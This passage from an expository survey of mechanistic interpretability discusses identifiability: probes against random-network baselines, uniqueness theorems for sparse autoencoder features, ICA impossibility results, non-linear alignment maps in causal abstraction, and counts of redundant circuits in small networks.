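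The counterfactual is about which value of h would have made the model refuse one particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. We can't learn this from an average over prompts. The rise from 500 to 700 refusals could come from 200 prompts that switched to refusal, or from 350 that switched to refusal and 150 that switched to compliance, and a safety team would care which had happened.

Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, meaning data in which somebody has varied the relevant concept in a known way. This seems too pessimistic for a claim about one stated edit to one prompt, because a researcher can run the network twice on that prompt, with the same random numbers, and change only h. Claims about concepts are still hard to verify. To test "It would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", a researcher would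 need to know which change to h amounts to recognising harm, and rerunning the network can't show this.

How much ambiguity is tolerable depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs the features only up to a linear remixing, that steering a model may need only the right subspace, and that editing one piece of knowledge needs the individual elements. For example, knowing the plane that contains the weekdays but not each day's position in it could be enough for steering but not for editing. Mathematical theorems address the assumptions under which data determine the individual elements.

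Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often claims go beyond the evidence. For each claim, they compared the rung of the method with the rung that the wording suggests, and found that about half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. For example, researchers commonly used "encodes" or "the circuit" to describe results from activation patching, in which they overwrite a component's activation with one recorded on another input. The annotators assigned common verbs to rungs, and many researchers may use those verbs without intending a causal claim, so the figure is an upper estimate of how often the wording is too strong and doesn't show that half the findings are wrong.

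### An explanation as the answer to a set of queries

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified regions of the salmon's brain as predictive of the people's emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean a plausible explanation of a network known to contain no relevant mechanism, usually because its weights are random.

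In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, their statistical test detected no difference at any layer between the real model and the copies. The improvement over guessing and the improvement over a random network are different estimands, and only the second bears on what training has put into the model.

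The claim that BERT represents parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, can refer to at least three quantities, and the results for these don't contradict each other. Joshi and colleagues cite a probe that reads parts of speech from BERT with more than 97 per cent accuracy. When Méloux and colleagues compared BERT with random networks, they found that only the middle layers stood out, because much of the part-of-speech information is already present in the vectors that represent individual words. Joshi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which removing this information from BERT's activations hardly affected its language modelling.

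Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers treat an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network when someone asks certain questions about it. They define an interpretability task by three choices:

- μ, a distribution of queries about the network, such as "what is the output on these inputs if this head is set to zero?"
- ℰ, the class of admissible explanations, such as all subgraphs or all linear probes
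- D, a measure of the discrepancy between the surrogate's answer and the network's

The error of an explanation e is its average discrepancy over the queries,

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)], with q drawn from μ,

and the best explanation is the member of ℰ with the lowest L. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has that lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has declared irrelevant in advance.

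In metrological terms, the triple defines the measurand. It replaces "the circuit for this behaviour" with "the subgraph in ℰ with the lowest average discrepancy D on the queries μ", just as "the diameter" became "the largest inscribed cylinder at 20 °C". Existing methods already make these choices implicitly. For example, a test of circuit faithfulness takes subgraphs as the admissible explanations, ablates everything outside each candidate, and compares the outputs.

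A tiny network shows how the choice of queries affects the errors of candidate circuits. Its input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1. The candidates for "the circuit" are the four subsets of these two nodes, with nodes outside the subset set to 0. The usual test has only one query, the output for each X. Méloux and colleagues add four queries that force A or B to 0 or 1. If X is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and all five queries have equal weight, the errors are as follows.

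| Candidate circuit | Error with the one usual query | Error with all five queries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits are perfect under the usual query. The circuit containing only A and the one containing only B tie for smallest, and because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, no preference for simplicity that treats them alike can break the tie. The added queries break it because when the experimenter forces B to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input, while the circuit containing only A still outputs X.

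The example also shows how much "the circuit" can vary with its definition, even with complete information about the network. If it means the smallest part that reproduces the behaviour, the circuit is either A or B. If it means the nodes that change the output when removed one at a time, the circuit is empty, because the remaining node always compensates. If it means everything that takes part, the circuit is both A and B.

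### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four failure modes, each with a counterpart in workshop measurement. Estimation error is the scatter from limited data, random seeds and uncorrected multiple comparisons, and corresponds to an instrument's uncertainty. Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation fits badly, as a circle fits a lobed bore badly. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as several different measurements of the bore fit the word "diameter". A mismatch between estimand and claim occurs when a researcher measures one quantity and reports another, for example by measuring how well a probe can decode a concept and reporting that the network computes it.

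Better statistics can reduce estimation error, and a comparison with random networks exposes many mismatches. Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the deepest of the four problems and trace it to underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification mainly affects probes, SAEs and other methods that predict something from recorded data, because many different models can predict the same data equally well. The remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for instance by limiting how complicated a probe may be. Overdetermination mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery. It occurs when a network has several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, as in the example with A and B. The remedy is to add queries, usually more targeted interventions. The experimenter knew which interventions would separate the candidates in the tiny network, but finding them in a large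 network, where a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, is an unsolved problem.

"Identifiable" has a slightly different meaning in the two frameworks. A researcher who has only recordings of a model's ordinary behaviour can't work out p(y | do(h := h̃)), so Joshi and colleagues would call this estimand unidentifiable from the recordings. It still has a definite value, which the researcher can find by performing the intervention. Only the tie between A and B is definitional uncertainty, because the definition allows both answers and even running the network in every possible way would not break the tie.

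A single report can contain both an identifiable claim and an unidentifiable one. Méloux and colleagues point out that the effect of ablating a given component in a given way is fully identifiable, but people often conclude from it that the mechanism resides in that component, which is not identifiable. If a second pathway would also have sufficed, the measured effect is still correct, but the mechanism has no single location.

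### Who chooses the target

Once someone fixes the triple, finding the best explanation is an objective problem. But Méloux and colleagues accept that no triple is correct independently of a purpose. An engineer who wants to switch off the tiny network's behaviour has to disable both A and B, so the useful circuit includes both. A colleague who wants the smallest working copy needs only one of them. Both have given complete definitions, but these can't determine which of the two circuits should be called "the circuit".

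A researcher can also make an answer unique by restricting ℰ. If the only non-empty circuit in ℰ is the one that contains A, then A is the answer. Méloux and colleagues allow this but require the researcher to report the restriction so that readers can treat it as an assumption. This helps because such restrictions are usually hidden in the choice of method, but readers must still judge whether the assumption is reasonable.

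Even a carefully stated intervention can leave open whether the rest of the system is allowed to adjust. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. When experimenters briefly silence a certain brain region, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The effect of removing the region therefore depends on whether the rest of the brain has time to adjust. Similarly, when a researcher ablates an attention head in a language model, later components partly compensate within the same run, by an amount that varies with the input. The size of the head's effect depends on whether the researcher lets those components respond or holds them at their original values.

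A realist would object that researchers don't choose the target. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour. This "ur-explanation" consists of the computations over learned representations that lead from input to output. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values, and not just its outputs, closely match the network's activations at each layer, on inputs from a stated distribution.

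In the tiny network, this definition picks out the circuit with both nodes without any interventions, because the circuit with only A leaves B at 0 when the network sets it to 1. The realists have one definite target in a case where the usual test allows three. Their definition still leaves gaps. If B were in a later layer than A, an explanation in which B copies A would give the same values on every input as one in which B copies X, although the two describe different wiring. A complete list of the network's own operations would also match perfectly while explaining very little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect a good explanation to compress what it explains, but then somebody has to decide how much mismatch to accept for a given amount of brevity, much as the user of an SAE has to choose λ. Méloux and colleagues don't reject realism, but reply that anyone who hopes to recover the true algorithm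 needs evidence that singles it out, so the realist faces the question of identifiability too.

Hu and colleagues treat the kind of object that does the explaining, whether neuron, feature, circuit or the geometry of a whole population of neurons, as a hypothesis that experiments can count against. Their position lies between choosing the object freely and having it given in advance. Researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at the level where their tool returned something interesting. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, neuroscientists could still decode the details of a task from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons, so a study of selective neurons alone would have missed much of the organisation. The opposite error is also possible, since other researchers have found single units in image networks that are interpretable and change the output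 when manipulated.

They advise specifying the behaviour precisely and then testing the neighbouring levels. A researcher who has found a selective unit should check whether the rest of the population can still perform the computation without it, and one who has found a pattern across the population should check whether a few units would account for it. For the weekdays, the researcher would compare how well single directions and the whole plane explain the model's answers to questions about dates. If every explanation built from one direction leaves large errors that the plane removes, the researcher has evidence from the model, rather than from a convention, that the single direction was the wrong kind of object. The test is less decisive when several kinds of object pass it. A plane and seven dictionary entries might predict the model's answers equally well, and Hu and colleagues allow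 that different levels may each capture part of a mechanism.

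## Mathematical results on when features are unique

Even after a researcher decides that features are directions, many lists of directions may fit the same activations. Uniqueness theorems give conditions under which only one list fits, apart from harmless differences such as the order of its entries.

Most work on SAEs relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which is roughly that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. As an equation,

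f(x) = A z(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the activation for an input x, a list of d numbers. Each column aᵢ of the matrix A is the direction of one feature, and zᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in x. For any one input, at most K of the M strengths are nonzero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) calls such features atoms and proves several theorems about when activations determine them.

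### How sparsity makes recovery possible

Even if A is known, getting z(x) from f(x) requires solving d equations for M unknowns. Peng and colleagues study embedding models, which turn a text into one list of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers, and there are probably many more concepts than that. When M is larger than d, A has no inverse, and infinitely many lists z satisfy the equations. Allowing at most K non-zero strengths can reduce these to one.

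When K = 1 in the toy network with five arrows in a plane, every activation lies along a single arrow, so it determines which feature is on and how strongly. When K = 2, "features 1 and 3 are on at strength 1" and "feature 2 is on at strength 0.62" produce the same activation. Their difference is the vector (1, −0.62, 1, 0, 0), which A maps to zero.

Two descriptions with at most K non-zero strengths differ by a list with at most 2K non-zero entries. Nobody can confuse them if A never turns such a list into zero. Peng and colleagues require slightly more, a condition called the lower restricted isometry property. For every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries,

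‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It limits how much a small error in the activation can change the strengths. For five arrows of length 1 and K = 1, γ can be as large as 0.44, so if two activations differ by 0.01, their strengths differ by at most 0.01/0.44, or about 0.023. For K = 2, no positive γ works.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space very probably satisfy this condition, even when they far outnumber the dimensions. But training doesn't pick directions at random, and two features that point almost the same way come close to violating it. If the angle between them is 5 degrees, γ can't exceed 0.06. The idealised weekday circle would violate the condition outright if each day were a feature with a direction in the same plane, because any three directions in a plane can be weighted so that they cancel out. Peng and colleagues suggest that curved shapes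 can also arise from features that have unrelated directions but tend to be active together. They report that small sets of SAE features reproduce such shapes for dates and colour codes.

### A unique efficient dictionary

Peng and colleagues postulate that there is a dictionary A with M entries that satisfies the isometry condition and reproduces f(x) exactly for every input, using at most K entries at a time and no negative strengths. Real SAEs always leave some error, so nobody has observed such a dictionary.

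They also assume that z is rich. For every choice of K atoms, there must be inputs on which exactly those atoms are active, and the strengths must vary too much to fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. With K = 2, this means the ratio of the two strengths takes infinitely many values. Peng and colleagues illustrate the need for variety with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. That person could use the single word "sidewalktree" for both, but would need separate words after seeing a tree on its own.

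Now suppose that a rival dictionary with m entries, of which at most k are active at a time, also satisfies the isometry condition and reproduces every activation exactly. Peng and colleagues call it efficient if any of these holds:

- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

By Theorem 1, any efficient rival must be the atomic dictionary, up to the order of its entries. Therefore, no exact dictionary can use fewer than K entries at a time, and any with fewer than M entries in total must use at least 2K of them on some input.

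The proof is short for a rival with the same M and K. Let K = 2, and let the atoms include cats, tennis and France. Texts about cats and tennis fill out a plane. The rival has only finitely many pairs of directions, so one pair must span that plane. Another pair must span the plane for cats and France. The two planes meet in a line, the direction for cats. Any four of the rival's directions are linearly independent, so the planes can meet in a line only if the two pairs share a direction, and this shared direction must be the direction for cats.

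A rival dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly but less efficiently. For example, someone could replace the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) with entries along (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Every activation that used the old pair is a positive combination of the new pair, but (1, 0) on its own now takes both entries, so some inputs would need K + 1 active entries instead of K. Because the new dictionary still fits the activations, the only reason to reject it is that it gives longer descriptions without having fewer entries.

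Peng and colleagues prove a stronger result about smaller dictionaries, which holds for almost every choice of directions. In d dimensions, a rival dictionary with M′ entries instead of M must use at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M of them on some input. For example, with 3,072 dimensions and 100,000 entries, a rival with a tenth fewer entries would need at least 309 active at once on some input. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and have released machine-checked proofs, so a mismatch between the assumptions and real networks is a bigger concern than an error in the algebra.

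Richness is the assumption most likely to fail. Some features exclude each other; for example, a word can't begin with both "a" and "b". With 100,000 atoms and K = 32, there are about 4 × 10¹²⁴ combinations, and most will never occur in any text. Strictly, a model with a limited context length can't satisfy richness for K of 2 or more, because it has finitely many possible inputs, and finitely many points fit on finitely many lines. A dictionary with a separate direction for every text is then a possible alternative, provided that no two directions are too close together. This dictionary would need only one active entry at a time, but it would explain nothing.

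Peng and colleagues stress that Theorem 1 shows what follows if atoms exist, not that they exist. They add that someone could even take its strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, since SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different features.

### Dictionaries that are too small

An SAE may have far fewer entries than there are atoms, and some atoms may appear only rarely in its training texts. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers such an SAE. Theorem 1 doesn't, because the SAE's dictionary isn't exact.

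Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active on a training input, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms after the m most common. For any desired accuracy below perfection, there is a constant C such that a dictionary with m entries recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

Recovery means that some dictionary entry has nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same inputs. For example, if the probabilities fall in proportion to 1/i², where i is an atom's rank, then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers the atoms up to rank √(m/C). If C were 10, a dictionary with 1,000 entries would recover at least the 10 most common atoms, and one with 100,000 entries would recover at least the 100 most common.

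The actual guarantee is much weaker. For K = 32, the published proof gives a C above 10³⁰⁰⁰, so no atom in a realistic dictionary would qualify. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is fairly weak, and report that SAEs trained on simulated data recover a much larger share of the atoms than it guarantees. The theorem is better as evidence that small dictionaries can contain true atoms than as a prediction of how many they will contain.

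It also requires the dictionary's average squared error to be within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. The dictionary must use the right K, which nobody knows for a real model, although the simulations suggest some leeway. Exactly K atoms must be active on each input, with strengths that vary over the whole range from 0 to 1. Whenever one atom is active, every other atom must have at least some fixed probability of being absent. If two atoms always occur together in the training texts, no method can separate them using those texts.

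Under this theory, two SAEs can differ without either being wrong, because their dictionaries can be partial lists of the same atoms. For example, refusals are rare in general text and common in chats, so the atom for refusing harmful requests might fall below the threshold of an SAE trained on general text, leaving it without an entry for that atom. The theory also predicts that dictionaries of different sizes share their most common atoms. Peng and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 entries have matches in every larger one they trained.

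### Parents and children

The conditions of the first two theorems fail when one feature implies another. A text about jazz is also about music, so "jazz" never occurs without "music". Call music the parent, with strength z_p and direction a_p, and jazz the child, with strength z_c and direction a_c. For any λ of zero or more,

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p)

The right-hand side adds some of the parent's direction to the parent's term and takes the same amount away from the child's. Suppose that the parent's direction is (1, 0) and the child's is (0, 1), with strengths 2 and 1. The activation is (2, 1). With λ = 0.5, the parent's strength becomes 2.5 and the child's direction becomes (−0.5, 1), and 2.5·(1, 0) + 1·(−0.5, 1) is again (2, 1). The two descriptions also agree on other texts:

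| Text | Activation | Music and jazz strengths, λ = 0 | Music and jazz strengths, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz concert review | (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 2.5 and 1 |
| Notes on a jazz solo | (1, 3) | 1 and 3 | 2.5 and 3 |
| Opera review | (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Weather report | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In both descriptions, music is active on the same three texts and jazz on the same two. The direction for jazz differs by 27 degrees between them, and the strength of music also differs. With λ = 0, music is twice as strong in the concert review as in the notes on the solo, while with λ = 0.5 it is equally strong in both. In this example, many directions are possible for the jazz feature even though the texts on which it is active are fixed.

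The isometry condition limits how large λ can be, because a large λ turns the child's direction almost opposite to the parent's. With γ = 0.5, λ can be as large as 1.13 in this example, so the direction of jazz can vary by 49 degrees. This ambiguity in the definition matters little for flagging texts about jazz, but a researcher who steers a model by adding the jazz direction has to choose a λ.

Theorem 3 therefore has a weaker conclusion than Theorem 2. Peng and colleagues consider families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. They prove that for each member of every sufficiently common family, a large enough dictionary has an entry active on nearly the same inputs as that member, but they don't claim to recover the directions. Each family needs three dictionary entries, so T now covers the families after the m/3 most common ones.

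Even the pattern of activity depends on an assumption. If music and jazz always had equal strength in texts about jazz, a single entry along (1, 1) could represent both, and the entry for music could stay off in those texts, leaving fewer entries active. Researchers call this feature absorption because the child's entry (jazz) has absorbed the parent (music). Theorem 3 rules this out with the assumption that the strengths of parent and child vary enough relative to each other.

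### Independent factors without linearity

Statisticians encountered the problem of uniqueness long before SAEs. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover statistically independent sources from recorded mixtures of them, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. Whether the solution is unique depends on the kind of mixing and on how the sources vary. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that if the mixing is linear and the sources are Gaussian, the data determine the sources only up to an arbitrary rotation. For example, two independent Gaussian sources z₁ and z₂ of equal spread give the same distribution of data as (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent. If the sources aren't Gaussian, a rotation generally destroys their independence, so the solution becomes unique.

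Without linearity, the factors are again not unique. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions. Their argument includes a method for turning any two variables into independent ones. For example, given people's heights and weights, one can replace each weight with the person's percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is evenly spread from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and height and percentile together determine weight. The same method works starting from weight and using percentiles of height. Both pairs of independent factors reproduce the data perfectly, so independence alone doesn't reveal which factors produced the data.

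*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result about methods for finding the separate causes of variation in images, such as an object's shape and position. The theorem applies to two or more independent factors whose joint probability density is the product of the individual densities. For any such factors z, there are infinitely many invertible functions g for which g(z) has the same distribution as z, although changing any one factor changes every entry of g(z). A method that uses only unlabelled images can't determine whether z or g(z) produced them. Even if it recovers one set of factors perfectly, its output will mix together the factors in the other set.

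Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the task can be done on real data, but only if the data has structure and the method is suited to exploiting it. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

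Joshi and colleagues cite both impossibility results as a reason to doubt that SAE features are unique. But the results don't contradict Peng and colleagues, whose postulate allows fewer descriptions. Scrambling the atoms usually makes many of them active at once or requires a non-linear map from strengths to activations, and either change violates the postulate. Locatello and colleagues also study a different question, namely what produced the data, while Peng and colleagues study how a network's activations decompose.

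### Alignment maps without limits

The theorems so far concern whether features are unique. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) ask whether the algorithm a network implements is unique. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables and tries to show that a network implements it. An invertible alignment map rewrites each layer's activations as a new list of numbers and assigns parts of that list to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then replaces one part with its value from another input, converts the list back into activations and runs the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these tests in which the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

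One task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a map. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Replacing its value with the one from a sentence where the first person is the giver should change the answer to "Ben".

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network, under five conditions:

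- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of finite texts is.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. No two inputs share an activation, so each activation identifies its input. Because there are only countably many inputs, most of the space of activations is unused. When a swap produces a new combination, the map can convert it into an unused activation from which the later layers happen to give the right answer.

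The theorem's conditions can fail. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely give different inputs different activations, but they don't account for rounding in computer arithmetic. Some networks also can't produce every output. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that training will find it.

Their experiments show that training often does find such a map, even outside the theorem's conditions. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model begins to learn the sentence task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of the model's training, including when its weights were still random. A model that can't do the task doesn't implement an algorithm for it in any useful sense,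 so the map must have supplied much of the answer. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model.

The apparent location of a variable also depended on the kind of map. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easiest to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers vanished. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but if they allow all maps, the test becomes almost impossible to fail.

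The flexible maps had low accuracy on test sentences containing names that hadn't appeared in their training sentences. Researchers can therefore reject some maps by requiring them to work on new kinds of input, but they still have to decide which inputs are a fair test.

### Is the choice of class a discovery or a convention?

Whether features are unique depends on which class of descriptions researchers allow. The same activations may determine a single dictionary if researchers allow only efficient linear ones, but may fit almost any algorithm if they allow every invertible map. If the choice of class were arbitrary, features would be unique only by convention, just as a material has a single hardness number only once people agree on a test procedure.

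Sutter and colleagues nearly concede this. They find it suggestive that linear maps become more accurate as the model becomes more capable, but say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument for linearity. In some cases, a linear map scored higher than the network, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. Joshi and colleagues say identifiability is about what the evidence lets researchers recover, "not about what entities exist".

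Looking for sparse dictionaries is a convention, but that choice doesn't guarantee that any sparse dictionary will fit a model's activations. The activations a sparse dictionary can produce fill almost none of the space, just as five lines cover almost none of a plane. So if a dictionary of moderate size reproduced a model's activations on new texts almost exactly, using a few dozen entries at a time, this would be a discovery about the model.

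How closely people must agree on the tradeoff between a dictionary's size and the length of its descriptions also depends on what researchers find. If Peng and colleagues' assumptions hold, people can weigh the two quite differently and still choose the same dictionary. Only someone willing to accept descriptions at least twice as long in exchange for fewer entries would choose differently. If the assumptions hold only roughly, several dictionaries may be about equally good, and the choice between them depends on the weighting.

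The direction for jazz is partly a convention even when the assumptions of Theorem 3 hold. A researcher could define it as the one perpendicular to music, which gives (0, 1) in the example. That would make the direction unique without revealing anything new about the network. An experiment might give a better reason to choose one direction. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, a researcher can't distinguish (0, 1) from (−0.5, 1) from activations alone, but can add each direction to an activation and see how the later layers respond. If only one of them made the model write more about jazz without changing how much it wrote about other music, the researcher would have a reason to prefer that direction, provided that "the jazz feature" now means something the network uses as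 well as represents.

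## Experiments on small networks and networks with a planted answer

In a very small network, researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass a test. The count depends on how they define an explanation, as it did for the tiny network with two redundant units, h₁ and h₂ (the "OR network"). There, "the smallest sufficient set" is either {h₁} or {h₂}, while "every unit that matters in some context" is {h₁, h₂}. Researchers can't decide between these definitions by collecting more data.

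Data can be used to determine which logic gate the output unit computes. In normal operation h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so the only observable cases are (0, 0), which gives 0, and (1, 1), which gives 1. Four of the sixteen possible two-input gates fit these cases: OR, AND, "copy h₁" and "copy h₂". Forcing h₁ to 1 and h₂ to 0 gives 1, which rules out AND and "copy h₂". The reverse setting also gives 1, which rules out "copy h₁" and leaves OR.

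### Every explanation of an XOR network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports exhaustive counts for networks with a few more units. The main example is a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Some interpretability researchers find a circuit and then interpret its parts, while others propose an algorithm and then look for it in the activations. Méloux and colleagues tried both orders, with two searches for each.

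In the circuit search, they ran every subgraph with the rest of the network deleted and kept the subgraphs that computed XOR without errors. In the interpretation search, they went through each of these error-free circuits layer by layer. For each unit, they set an activation threshold, labeled the unit 1 above it and 0 below, and looked for a logic gate that would produce these labels from the labels of the unit's inputs.

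In the algorithm search, the team listed the formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT up to a fixed depth. In the mapping search, they assigned a formula's intermediate steps to groups of units and tested the assignment with interchange interventions, which swap activations. A mapping is perfect if every swap changes the output as the formula predicts.

| Search | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|
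| Circuits | 85 perfect circuits |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 535.8 per circuit on average, 45,543 in total |
| Algorithms | Two formulas tried by hand, and both fitted |
| Mappings of those two formulas | 159 perfect minimal mappings |

The network's 18 connections form about 262,000 subsets. Many of these contain no path from input to output, but the test also rejects most of the rest. The test therefore narrows down what counts as "the circuit for XOR" but doesn't identify a single circuit.

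Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on simple logic gates and varied the size of the hidden layers. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Some growth was to be expected, since the number of connections rises from 10 to 40 and the number of possible subsets of them rises from about a thousand to about a trillion.

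Training a network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no clear trend. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decline because a network trained on more gates has less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks, so counts from single-task networks may exaggerate the problem for them.

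Changing the training didn't remove the ambiguity. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several valid explanations.

### How many of these explanations conflict?

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. In the detailed results for a second XOR network of the same size, which had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, many explanations differ less than this definition suggests.

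For example, a unit in the second hidden layer has three activation levels, the lowest when the two inputs differ, the middle when both are 0, and the highest when both are 1. The unit represents "the inputs are equal" if the boundary is set at 0.151, and "both inputs are 1" if it is set at 0.397. Both labels are correct. The ambiguity arises because the search allows only two values per unit, and a description with three levels would remove it.

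Two gates also fit at the higher boundary. Their outputs differ only when one earlier unit indicates that both inputs are 1 and another indicates that both are 0. This never happens in normal operation, but an experimenter could force it to see which gate is right, as in the OR network.

The alternative algorithms are similarly close to each other. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings in this network. One amounts to "at least one input is on, and not both", and another to "it is not the case that both or neither are on". These are the same statement with the negations moved, and the mappings assign "both" and "not both" to the same unit. The other two formulas only add a second check that at least one input is on. A programmer would probably regard all four as versions of one algorithm.

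A difference in location remains because either of two units in the first hidden layer can represent "at least one input is on", the same redundancy as with h₁ and h₂. The totals in the hundreds of thousands are therefore a poor measure of the number of real alternatives, but the network still has more than one.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits in language models are also different mechanisms. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". Circuits extracted separately for rare and common tokens had different connections. But the connections found for one frequency band also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands achieved at least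 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search algorithm picks from a class of interchangeable circuits. Their tests did detect a difference in a control experiment on small transformers that used different components for two rules.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite, that circuits obtained by varying seven choices in the analysis were not functionally interchangeable. Both results can be right, because one came from changing the input tokens and the other from changing the analysis. If circuits are interchangeable, researchers can define the target as the whole class and accept any member as correct. Otherwise, they have to specify which choices of analysis belong to the definition.

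### Objections about scale and strictness

The networks in these counts are tiny. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks so should show why the problem would disappear. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. They searched its last layers separately and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Each of these can be joined to the complete earlier layers to form a perfect circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least as many. This shows that the ambiguity also occurs with more complicated data, but the part they searched had only 21 connections.

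*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a language model can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The proof relies on different subsets of connections having nearly equal total effects. Suppose that 20 connections each add between 0 and 1 to the score of an answer. They form about a million subsets, whose totals all lie between 0 and 20, so at least two totals must be within 0.00002 of each other. If the answer outscores the alternatives by a clear margin, such a small difference doesn't change the prediction. The number of subsets doubles with each extra connection, so larger models allow more near-matches, but each further input or intervention that a circuit must get right makes a near-match less likely.

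Exhaustive search is also possible in a pre-trained model if researchers restrict it to a few neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions with an intermediate step, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba. For each question he selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. He overwrote the activations in each subset with those from a simpler question, which for the riddle was "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and checked whether the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

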